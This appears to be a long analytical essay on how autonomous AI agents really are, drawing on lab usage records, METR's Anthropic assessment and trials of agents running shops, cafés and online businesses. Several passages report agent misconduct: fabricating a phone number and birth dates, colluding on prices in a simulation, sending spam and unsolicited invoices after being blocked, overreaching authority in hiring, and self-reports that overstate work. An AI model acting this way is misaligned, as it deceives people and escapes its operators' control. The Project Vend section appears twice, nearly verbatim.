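A single success proves that something is possible. Before September 2026, it was reasonable to doubt that a team of agents could solve a Millennium Prize problem at any price, but it no longer is. Demonstrations are especially useful as early warnings, because benchmarks rarely give agents $20,000 or let a person fix an irrelevant obstacle. Carlini built the compiler to learn what models could "just barely achieve" and to prepare for what later models would do reliably.

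As with Replit's DataCat, one success is weak evidence about reliability. Even if a company made only one attempt and it succeeded, the result would rule out only success rates below 5% at the usual 95% confidence level. If the company may have made other, unpublished attempts, the result would not rule out even those low rates. A system that succeeds one time in ten has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts.

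A demonstration can also exaggerate how much the agents did alone unless its organisers record every intervention. Kapoor and colleagues recorded every intervention when they had an agent create a simple breathing-exercise app and publish it in Apple's App Store. People intervened five times, but only once because of a mistake by the agent, which had lost track of some login details. The records also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's review form. Neither problem would have been apparent from the published app alone.

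Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing these records and, where possible, reporting how success varies with the number of attempts and the money spent. They point out that nobody can afford to repeat experiments of this size hundreds of times. But twenty repeats would distinguish a system that usually succeeds from one that rarely does. For the compiler, twenty repeats would have cost about $400,000, far less than OpenAI spent on Navier–Stokes.

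## Records of agents at work inside AI companies

Companies can choose which demonstrations to publish, but records of their staff's daily work also include the failures. The tasks in these records are real jobs that researchers wanted done, and nobody has rewritten them so that a program can grade them. The records can also show how often a person stepped in.

AI companies decide which figures to release. Their staff are unusually well placed to use agents because they build the models, so an ordinary company would probably get worse results.

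### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI has released the most detail, in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) and a November post with the same main title. In the first, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The second post measured how often agents finish tasks without that direction. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed, without anyone intervening, 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

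Agents' success depends heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without intervention 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote code for running finished models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The summary of a TechRadar article by Udinmwen (2026) presents the second figure as a 75% failure rate, which is too high because it includes tasks that agents finished with some help.

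Researchers' use of agents grew very quickly between the two posts:

| Daily use of agents | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher, at public prices | Over $600 | $2,400 |
| Researcher at the 90th percentile, at public prices | Over $7,000 | $23,000 |
| Agent workdays per human workday | 3.1 | 5.7 |

At public prices, the median OpenAI researcher would now spend the $3,000 that Replit gave its agents for DataCat in little more than a day. Some of the growth in spending may come from more expensive models, and OpenAI's own costs differ from public prices.

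An agent workday is eight hours of running time, so 5.7 of them are about 46 hours, which is possible only because researchers run several agents at once. An agent that spends four hours on a dead end still adds half a workday to the total. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly objects that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times as much running time produces 3.1 times as much science. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a series of forum comments, notes that the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off by November, although researchers' use of agents had grown about tenfold since July. This could be because computing power for experiments was short, or because agents produced a lot of work of little value.

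The researchers OpenAI interviewed gave some support to the second explanation. They criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", meaning careless work that AI produces in bulk. They said people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but that Codex had helped generate key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

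### How OpenAI decides whether an agent succeeded

In September, OpenAI explained that an AI classifier judges whether agents succeed. OpenAI groups the tasks by how long it estimates a person would take to do them, and leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. The November figures use an updated method, so the two posts' success rates are not directly comparable.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes could easily distort the results. Researchers can quickly tell whether a repaired program runs, but may never find out whether an agent's analysis was right. If the excluded tasks are mostly analyses, the published rates describe the work that is easiest to check. The classifier may also be too lenient, as the Center for AI Safety's AI judge of freelance projects was.

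Another problem with the trend, which OpenAI acknowledges, is that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of routine repairs and 10% of difficult programming tasks, and never improve. If researchers learn to delegate mostly repairs, raising their share of the tasks from 26% to 72%, the overall success rate doubles from 23% to 46%. Grouping tasks by length does not prevent this, because a three-hour repair and a three-hour design problem fall into the same group.

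The bias could also run the other way, because researchers may give agents harder work as they come to trust them, which would hide some of the improvement. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that outside the company, the share of individual Codex users who had delegated at least one task of over eight hours rose almost tenfold during the first half of 2026. OpenAI could settle the question by giving an old model and a new one the same sample of delegated tasks.

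### Code at Google and Anthropic

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's figures cover code changes rather than delegated tasks.

This is compatible with OpenAI's 46%, which covers only the jobs that researchers chose to give to an agent, while Google's figure also includes changes that nobody would have tried to delegate. It also shows that the authorship of code is weak evidence of autonomy. An engineer who explains a change, rejects two attempts and accepts the third is still running the project, even though AI wrote all of the code.

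Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. According to The Rundown AI, the share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt, under human supervision. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to put it into use. The engineer was an approver on the scale of Feng and colleagues. The measure weights tasks by how long they would take people, and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

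### METR's assessment of Anthropic

For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the outside group METR spent eleven weeks examining data on Anthropic's models, computing power, staffing and use of AI, and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

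METR concluded that Anthropic had probably been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. The estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks, a limit AP (2026) omitted when it reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

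The result depends on the method. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, without AI's help Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

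Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, so the redactions don't suggest that it hid a different verdict. But METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge between them.

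Grendel1209 argues that OpenAI's records cast doubt on METR's conclusion that AI has doubled Anthropic's pace. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so OpenAI should have seen a large gain too, but its number of experiments per researcher stayed flat, which suggests it did not. Google also reported no significant acceleration in its AI progress in October, according to Decrypt. This is evidence against a doubling across AI companies, but it does not refute METR's estimate for Anthropic. Researchers can make faster progress by choosing better experiments instead of running more, and the companies may face different bottlenecks.

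### Do the records contradict the benchmarks?

Naam argues that they do. The ratios given earlier, 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, compare each company's 80% horizon with an estimate on METR's scale for a matching model. When Naam instead compares the companies' horizons with that of the best model on 1 September, an estimated 26.7 hours, the ratios rise to 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google. That implies internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

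The larger ratios are probably exaggerated, and the smaller ones are much more plausible. The three curves applied earlier to METR's 27-hour horizon for 50% success put the best public model's 80% horizon between about four and nine hours, which is roughly 20 to 45 times as long as 12 minutes.

OpenAI's published success rates also suggest a short horizon. If the typical task in each group is near the geometric midpoint of its range (2.8 and 5.7 hours), a logistic curve through the two October rates gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The 80% figure is rough because it extrapolates from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. At 50% success, METR's 27 hours is only about 12 times as long. Naam's choice of 80% makes the disagreement look larger, although 80% is closer to what most people would want from an agent they leave alone.

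Naam lists three objections to the argument: some of the tasks may be impossible, the index used for the conversion may not be the right measure, and Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies.

**Impossible or badly specified tasks.** Benchmark designers can remove impossible tasks, but a researcher may unknowingly delegate one. If a fifth of delegated tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent succeeds only 80% of the time. The table shows how much this could matter, using the same curve for the possible tasks.

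| Share of tasks that are impossible | Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| None | 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| One quarter | 50% | 1.3 hours | 4.8 hours |
| One quarter | 80% | 22 minutes | 58 minutes |

If a quarter of the tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon in October is more than three times as long as if none are. Naam argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown far more slowly than forecasts based on METR's data. The rows that assume no impossible tasks support this, with the 80% horizon growing only from 13 minutes to 16. If a quarter are impossible, however, the 50% horizon doubles about every 3.7 months, almost exactly METR's rate. The one-quarter share is an assumption because OpenAI has not published the real figure, and changes in what researchers delegate could have produced either trend.

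This objection supports using the benchmarks to measure what agents can do, but it offers little reassurance to someone who wants to delegate a project, because their instructions will sometimes be vague or contradictory too. Unlike a contractor, who would ask what they meant, an agent has to guess if its owner can only stop it.

METR times people who are new to a project, while an OpenAI researcher already knows the company's code and might take three hours on a job that would take a newcomer ten. If OpenAI bases its estimates on a researcher who knows the code, its agents' horizons will look shorter than they would under METR's method. ErnestScribbler estimates that errors in METR's human times could also account for a factor of 2.3 in the gap between OpenAI's and METR's horizons, although they could equally make the gap wider.

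The records also differ from benchmarks because researchers can intervene. An agent in a benchmark can spend an hour finding and fixing its own mistake, but a researcher who sees the mistake may correct it at once to save time. The task then no longer counts as a success without intervention, even if the agent would have recovered. OpenAI's figures therefore underestimate what agents could do alone, by an unknown amount.

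According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded at 76% of the company's hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. This is far higher than OpenAI's 35% or 46%, but the two companies may define difficulty and success differently. Anthropic also reported that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August, which suggests that people still led most of the work there too. Naam points out that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders cannot properly compare the two companies. Even if Anthropic is ahead, that would not explain the gap at OpenAI and Google.

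Impossible tasks and mismatched measures could explain most of Naam's gap. If a quarter of the tasks are impossible, METR's 80% horizon is only about four to nine times as long as OpenAI's, and researchers' knowledge of their own code might explain much of the remaining difference. The evidence therefore firmly supports Naam's warning that a benchmark horizon greatly overstates how long an agent can be left alone with ordinary work. It gives weaker support to the claim that real-world ability is growing much more slowly than the benchmarks suggest.

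### Speeding people up without replacing them

An agent can help a person work much faster without being able to replace them. If a person still has to do a tenth of the work on each project, none of the projects would finish without that person.

METR's assessment of Anthropic is evidence of this kind of speed-up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster the researchers themselves must be working if AI has doubled overall progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The estimate has three steps:

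- Progress comes from both more computing power and better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they must improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
- Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times.
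- New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the speed-up needed by now is larger, perhaps ten times.

The answer is very uncertain because each step depends on a simple economic model. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about twelve times, but these reports may be too high. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported a median threefold speedup from AI tools, but said the tools had raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic cautions in *When AI builds itself* that an eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

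Even if the work went ten times faster, the researcher would still be in charge. In September, OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system. Very little of what its agents wrote was high-level planning. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the *successful* tasks of four to eight hours.

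The October rates can be used to estimate roughly how often agents would fail or need a person on a larger project. A 200-hour project contains about 35 tasks of 5.7 hours each. If agents complete 35% of them without help, about 23 will fail or need a person. Even at 79%, the rate for monitoring training runs, about seven will. Somebody also has to divide the project into tasks, which OpenAI's researchers had already done before they delegated anything.

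Agents have replaced people in some supporting roles. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance has fallen, and one team has stopped holding them, because agents are good at this kind of troubleshooting. In the November survey, the median researcher was hypothetically willing to give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents. Agents are therefore very valuable to a team, but this does not mean they could do the work without the other 60%.

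The records can't show how many interventions were necessary. Researchers sometimes rescue a failing agent, but they also step in to save it a few minutes or because they have changed their minds about what they want. OpenAI could find out by choosing some delegated tasks at random, leaving the agents alone until they finish or run out of money, and comparing the results with those of similar tasks where researchers could help. If the agents did nearly as well alone, companies could drop much of the supervision.

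## Trials in which agents hold money and run businesses

Researchers at AI companies give their agents computers, accounts and tasks. An agent that runs a business has to decide what to sell, find customers and pay the bills. The goal is open-ended, but the result is a sum of money, which leaves less room to argue about whether the agent's work is any good. Since 2025, companies have had agents run vending machines, a shop, a café and about two dozen online businesses, and most of these ventures have lost money.

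Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and, without telling Claudius, also played the part of its wholesaler.

Claudius lost money. Its worst loss came from tungsten cubes, which it bought in quantity after they became a craze among the staff and then sold for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although nearly all of its customers were Anthropic employees. When someone pointed this out, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

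Anthropic blamed many of these mistakes on the scaffold, and suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to customers' requests. The second phase changed the scaffold, the instructions and the model. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an inventory system that always showed what Claudius had paid for each item, a customer database, a web browser, and payment links that let it collect money before ordering. Claudius also had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. These checks raised prices and lengthened waits, but Anthropic counts them among the most useful changes.

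Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager called Seymour Cash, with much less success. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, each of which cost the shop all the revenue from a sale instead of part of it. Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. Anthropic points out that the manager and the shopkeeper ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. Any verifier built on the same model as the agent it checks has this weakness.

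By the end of 2025, weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. It's hard to say why, because Anthropic changed so much at once and staff had also grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals. When Wall Street Journal reporters got their own machine, they talked the agent into "giving away its entire inventory for free", according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

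The improved agents still failed to recognize illegal deals. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It also had no authority to hire anyone. Employees happened to notice both problems in time.

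People also approved every purchase, because Anthropic never gave Claudius access to a payment system. They delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and got the agents out of bad deals. On Feng and colleagues' scale of autonomy, a person with that much control is at least an approver.

The sums were small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports a little over $14,000 in sales, not profits, from seven machines with more than 500 users. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of a later post by the company, says the best models could run a vending machine at a profit by late 2025. That is the company's own judgment, and its best-documented machines were in an office full of people who liked the experiment.

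### What an agent needs to acquire resources

To turn a budget into a finished project, an agent needs an account to hold the money, a way to spend it, computers to run on, and people to do any physical work. It can arrange much of this through a browser. The research agents that wrote the two rejected papers rented their own chips. The AI testing company Andon Labs put an agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. Mona arranged electricity and internet, secured permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers, according to Landymore (2026) in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*.

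Agents can also handle most of the hiring. Fortune (2026) reports that when the café needed a barista, the lead agent posted job listings, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers.

The law is a bigger obstacle. An AI is not a legal person, so it can't own a bank account, sign a lease or employ anyone in its own name. A human or company has to do these things and accept the liability. Andon Labs, not the AI, legally employs the staff of its San Francisco shop. Organisers of online trials usually open the accounts in advance. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), each agent started with a bank account, an email address, a way to take card payments and its own computer.

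Even with those accounts, agents run into forms designed for humans. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, three leading models started 15 online businesses at the end of November 2026. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the models handled such forms very differently. GPT-6.2 Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false birth date, calling it "a false statement about identity". Gemini 4 Neon twice made up a birth date. The less scrupulous agent got further without help, so a person who tells an agent never to ask for help may be encouraging it to lie.

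### Project Vend

In early 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack. In *Project Vend*, Willison quotes its instructions, which told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and, without telling Claudius, acted as its wholesaler.

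Claudius lost money. Its worst loss was on tungsten cubes, a craze among the staff, which it bought in quantity and sold for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. After someone pointed this out, Claudius announced it would end discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

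Anthropic blamed many of these mistakes on the scaffold, and suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to customers' requests. For the second phase, Anthropic changed the scaffold, the instructions and the model. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an inventory system that always showed what Claudius had paid for each item, a database of customers, a web browser, and payment links that let it collect money before it ordered anything. Claudius also had to check prices and delivery times before it quoted them. This raised prices and lengthened waits, but Anthropic counts it among the most useful changes.

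Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager called Seymour Cash, with much less success. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but Cash tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which lose the shop all the revenue from a sale, while a discount loses only part of it. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic points out that the manager and the shopkeeper ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. Any verifier that runs on the same model as the agent it checks has this weakness.

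By the end of 2025, weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. It's hard to say why, because Anthropic had changed so much at once and the staff who bought from Claudius had grown tired of pressing it for deals. When Wall Street Journal reporters got their own machine, they manipulated the agent into "giving away its entire inventory for free", according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

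The improved agents still failed to recognize illegal deals, and in two cases a member of staff happened to notice the problem. Claudius and Cash were ready to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone.

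People also checked every purchase, because Anthropic never gave Claudius access to a payment system. They delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and got the agents out of bad deals. On Feng and colleagues' scale of autonomy, these people were at least approvers.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports only a little over $14,000 in sales, not profits, from seven vending machines with more than 500 users. The company later wrote that by late 2025 the best models could run a vending machine at a profit, according to a Japanese summary of its post, *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026). This is the company's own judgment, and its best-documented machines were in offices where staff knew they were taking part in an experiment.

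### The simulated vending machine

Andon Labs had started with a simulation, Vending-Bench, in which a model runs an imaginary vending machine for a year. When the company began work on it in late 2024, models had trouble carrying out several actions in a row. One tried to contact the FBI after wrongly concluding that criminals had hacked its bank account.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which the agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for its location. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, moves stock into the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. The run ends if the agent misses the daily fee for more than ten days in a row. Its score is its bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

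GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench 2 in September 2026 with an average of $15,515. Claude Opus 5 was second with $11,182, and Claude Opus 4.6, from early in the year, averaged $8,018. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, and concludes that the best models achieve only a small fraction of what a skilled human could. That estimate is a calculation, not a result from people playing the simulation. The original Vending-Bench did have a human baseline, and technews reports that Claude Opus 4 beat it in May 2025.

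The record score has risen by about $822 a month. At that rate, models would take nearly five years to reach $63,000, though there is no particular reason to expect progress to be linear.

Princeton's CEO-Bench, a newer simulation, puts a model in charge of an imaginary start-up for 500 days with $1 million in cash. According to 金融界's *AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, the start-up has 26 groups of customers. The agent can't see what each group will pay or how much it cares about quality, and has to infer both from sales, cancellations and complaints. Most models ended with less than they started with. Claude Fable 5 finished the better of its two runs with $47 million, and that run cost $386 in model fees.

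These simulations overstate how well the agents would do in a real business, probably mainly because the agents don't have to attract customers. In Vending-Bench, sales depend on the price, the season, the weather and the day of the week, so an agent that stocks sensible products at sensible prices will sell them. A real business has to get people's attention first. The simulated agent also moves stock with a command, has no staff, and signs no contracts, and its score leaves out the cost of running the model.

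In other respects the simulation is harder than running a real business. Nobody helps the agent or improves its tools partway through the year, as Anthropic did for Claudius. The agent can't switch from vending to a better business, and having a single machine limits its sales.

Models may also behave differently if they realise that a trial is simulated. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* describes how Andon Labs tries to deal with this by copying a real business at some moment and continuing the copy as a simulation. The company uses a simulation because real trials are very hard to repeat, whereas it can run the copy many times.

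This uncertainty matters most for behaviour that would be illegal in real life. In a competitive version of Vending-Bench, models running neighbouring machines could email one another under pseudonyms and began to coordinate prices. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Nobody knows whether the same models would try to fix prices with real vending machines.

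### A shop and a café with human staff

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened two businesses in which an AI manages people. One is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco whose manager, Luna, is an agent that runs on Anthropic's models. The shop came with a three-year lease, a credit card and $100,000, according to NDTV's *Andon Market*.

In the post *On Running a Real Business*, Andon Market's agent says it makes dozens of decisions a day about suppliers, prices, orders, schedules and the website, most of them without human input. It says it asks its human "Board" when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy. The post was a reply to sceptics, one of whom had asked for logs showing which decisions were made by humans and which by the AI. The agent's account of its own work is much weaker evidence than those logs would be, because coding agents often report broken work as complete.

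Luna eventually recommended dismissing an employee who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, a decision that newspapers reported in August. Luna had written a policy on lateness but had to be reminded of it, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. That headline overstates Luna's role, since humans reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. Pandey also reports that the agent had trouble acting without direct prompts.

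A manager that waits for prompts will miss problems that nobody mentions. This affects coding agents less because a failing test alerts them to an error, while a shop manager gets no alert when a bad product doesn't sell. SFGate published an account of a visit in September, which Slashdot summed up in the headline "No Customers, Nothing Useful, And Losing Money Fast".

Mona, the café's agent, originally ran on Google's Gemini and had a budget of about $21,000. Less than a month after opening, the café had taken $5,700 in sales, and Mona had spent more than $16,000. Andon Labs hoped that most of this spending was a one-off setup cost. Some of it was plainly wasteful, such as the 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins Mona bought for a café with a handful of employees. Mona also ordered too much bread on some days and ordered it too late for the baristas to make sandwiches on others.

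Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When it suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, the staff explained that they would probably explode. After fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

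Andon Labs blames the needless orders on the context window, because Mona loses track of an order once it drops out of the window. A scaffold can fix this with a stock list that the agent must read before ordering, much like the one that helped Claudius. A stock list would not fix gaps in practical knowledge, such as Mona not knowing that eggs explode.

ZenML reports that Gemini lost $6,000 before Andon Labs replaced it with a GPT model. The change does not seem to have made the café profitable. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that in November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the model alone cost at least as much as the café took in. So few sales could hardly cover one barista's wages, even if the manager ordered bread well.

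Andon Labs says rent and wages are the main difficulty, and expects better models to make both businesses profitable. It may be right, but a café can also fail because of its location, and many cafés run by people lose money in their first year. Measuring how much of the loss the AI caused would require running a very similar café with a human manager and the same budget.

### Starting a business from nothing

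Online businesses avoid rent and wages, and organisers can start many at once. Their main problem has been finding customers.

Bottleneck Labs first gave an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol $350, 24 hours and an existing iPhone app with 61 users. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* reports that the agent made several legitimate improvements to the app but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app gained five users and earned no revenue. The agent's balance fell by about $100, but Bottleneck Labs puts the total loss at $447, so running the model probably cost more than everything the agent bought.

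The company then gave seven models $300 each and told them to make as much money as they could in 72 hours. Their only revenue was $5 that one of them, Grok 4.5, had paid itself. Together they attracted 11 genuine visitors. Almost all chose to sleep for most of the time, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row.

The more active agents did more harm than the idle ones. Together they sent 2,797 emails, which Bottleneck Labs calls spam. When email providers blocked Qwen 3.8, it sent strangers 50 invoices for work they hadn't ordered, because the payment company would still deliver invoices. Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and cancelled the invoices.

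MMM-Bench used newer models and stricter rules. Each business had $1,000 and 77 hours. Agents could not get human help or contact strangers. They had to deliver within 24 hours, give refunds easily, and offer something a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. All 15 businesses lost money.

| Model (five businesses each) | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
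| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything. It spent little on advertising and interpreted the delivery rule so literally that it turned away customers who were willing to pay. An agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all three models, so ranking them by three-day profit favors caution more than ability.

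Fable 5.2 did much better than its rank implies. It sold energy-code reports to builders and printed funeral programmes at a day's notice, both sensible choices for a business that must deliver quickly. All of its sales came through Google ads, and 1.7% of the people who clicked bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. Its five businesses spent about $1,710 in total. At the 4% rate, the same spending would have brought in about $1,640, almost enough to break even.

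The average loss in MMM-Bench leaves out the cost of the model, which Andon Labs did not publish. In Bottleneck Labs' trial, model fees came to about $400 per agent over a similar length of time. Fees of that size would more than triple the average loss.

The trial also lasted only 77 hours, and human founders would probably be losing money at that point too. The agents still had about 82% of their capital. According to Faisal, Andon Labs concludes that the best models can't yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. Fable's results give this conclusion some support, but the other two models' results give it very little.

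Asking for donations may be easier than selling. In the AI Village, a public experiment run by AI Digest, four agents had a month in spring 2025 to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as they could. They raised about $2,000, more than twice what the 15 businesses in MMM-Bench took in, even though they ran on much weaker models. But viewers could watch the agents live and offer advice in the chat, and many donors may have given because they enjoyed the experiment. Agents would probably raise less once the novelty wore off.

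### Steve-001 and NanoCorp

Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up, buys businesses that already have customers, so its system does not have to find the first ones. The system, Steve-001, is a network of agents that runs three small digital businesses. According to figures that Skyfall gave Stanciuc for *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (2026), one business's monthly revenue has risen by 127.7%, another's is still 3% below its level at purchase, and the third business is too new to assess.

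Steve can recover from some of its failures. Two of its agents once got stuck passing a website update back and forth because neither took responsibility and one lacked the access to make the change. Steve eventually changed its own rules and added a coordinating agent to settle such disputes.

A human owner still sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. Skyfall also chose which businesses to buy, and a good choice could account for much of the growth. The percentages measure revenue, so they would be the same even if Steve had spent more on advertising than the advertising earned. They also depend on the starting point, since a business with $500 in monthly revenue would need only about $640 more to grow by 127.7%.

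The most important missing comparison is with a human buyer. New owners often raise prices or fix things a tired seller had neglected, and revenue can rise a lot without any AI. Two results as different as 127.7% and −3% are also too few for even their average to mean much. Skyfall could buy a dozen similar businesses, randomly assign half to Steve and half to human managers, and compare the profits after a year. The humans might win, since people did several times better than the leading models of the time in a simulated amusement park that Skyfall published in late 2025, though those models are now old.

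NanoCorp offers to create and run a very small company without human intervention. It claims its customers created more than 6,000 autonomous companies in a month. Journal du Net's *NanoCorp* (2026) tested the service in September by asking for a fictional company that checks whether AI agents can find and understand a business's website.

The journalists found that the product did much more than generate a home page. An agent searched for existing competitors, asked the journalists questions about the idea, and suggested prices and ways to find customers, including emails to prospects and paid advertisements. It then wrote the pitch and planned the site's design and features. The journalists had used another AI tool to write the original proposal, so people supplied little more than the idea and some answers.

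This supports the promise that an AI can set up a company, but not the promise that the company will run itself successfully, because a fictional business doesn't test whether customers will pay. The figure of 6,000 has the same limitation. MMM-Bench also shows that AI can set up companies, but ten of the 15 businesses that leading models launched in it never made a sale.

### How close agents are to passing Suleyman's test

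To pass Suleyman's test, an AI must turn $100,000 into $1 million within a few months. In simulations, agents already exceed that tenfold return, but over a longer time. GPT-6 Astra multiplied $500 by 31 in a simulated year, and Fable 5 multiplied $1 million by 47 in 500 simulated days. In the real world, Andon Market started with the same $100,000 and was losing it fast five months later.

| Trial | Result | What people still did |
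|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, second phase | Few loss-making weeks | Checked purchases, stocked shelves, stopped bad deals |
| Andon Market | Losing money in September 2026 | Employed the staff, advised the agent, carried out a dismissal |
| Stockholm café | Unprofitable in November 2026 | Made and served the food, caught ordering mistakes |
| Bottleneck Labs' seven businesses | No revenue | Opened the accounts, halted the run, cancelled invoices |
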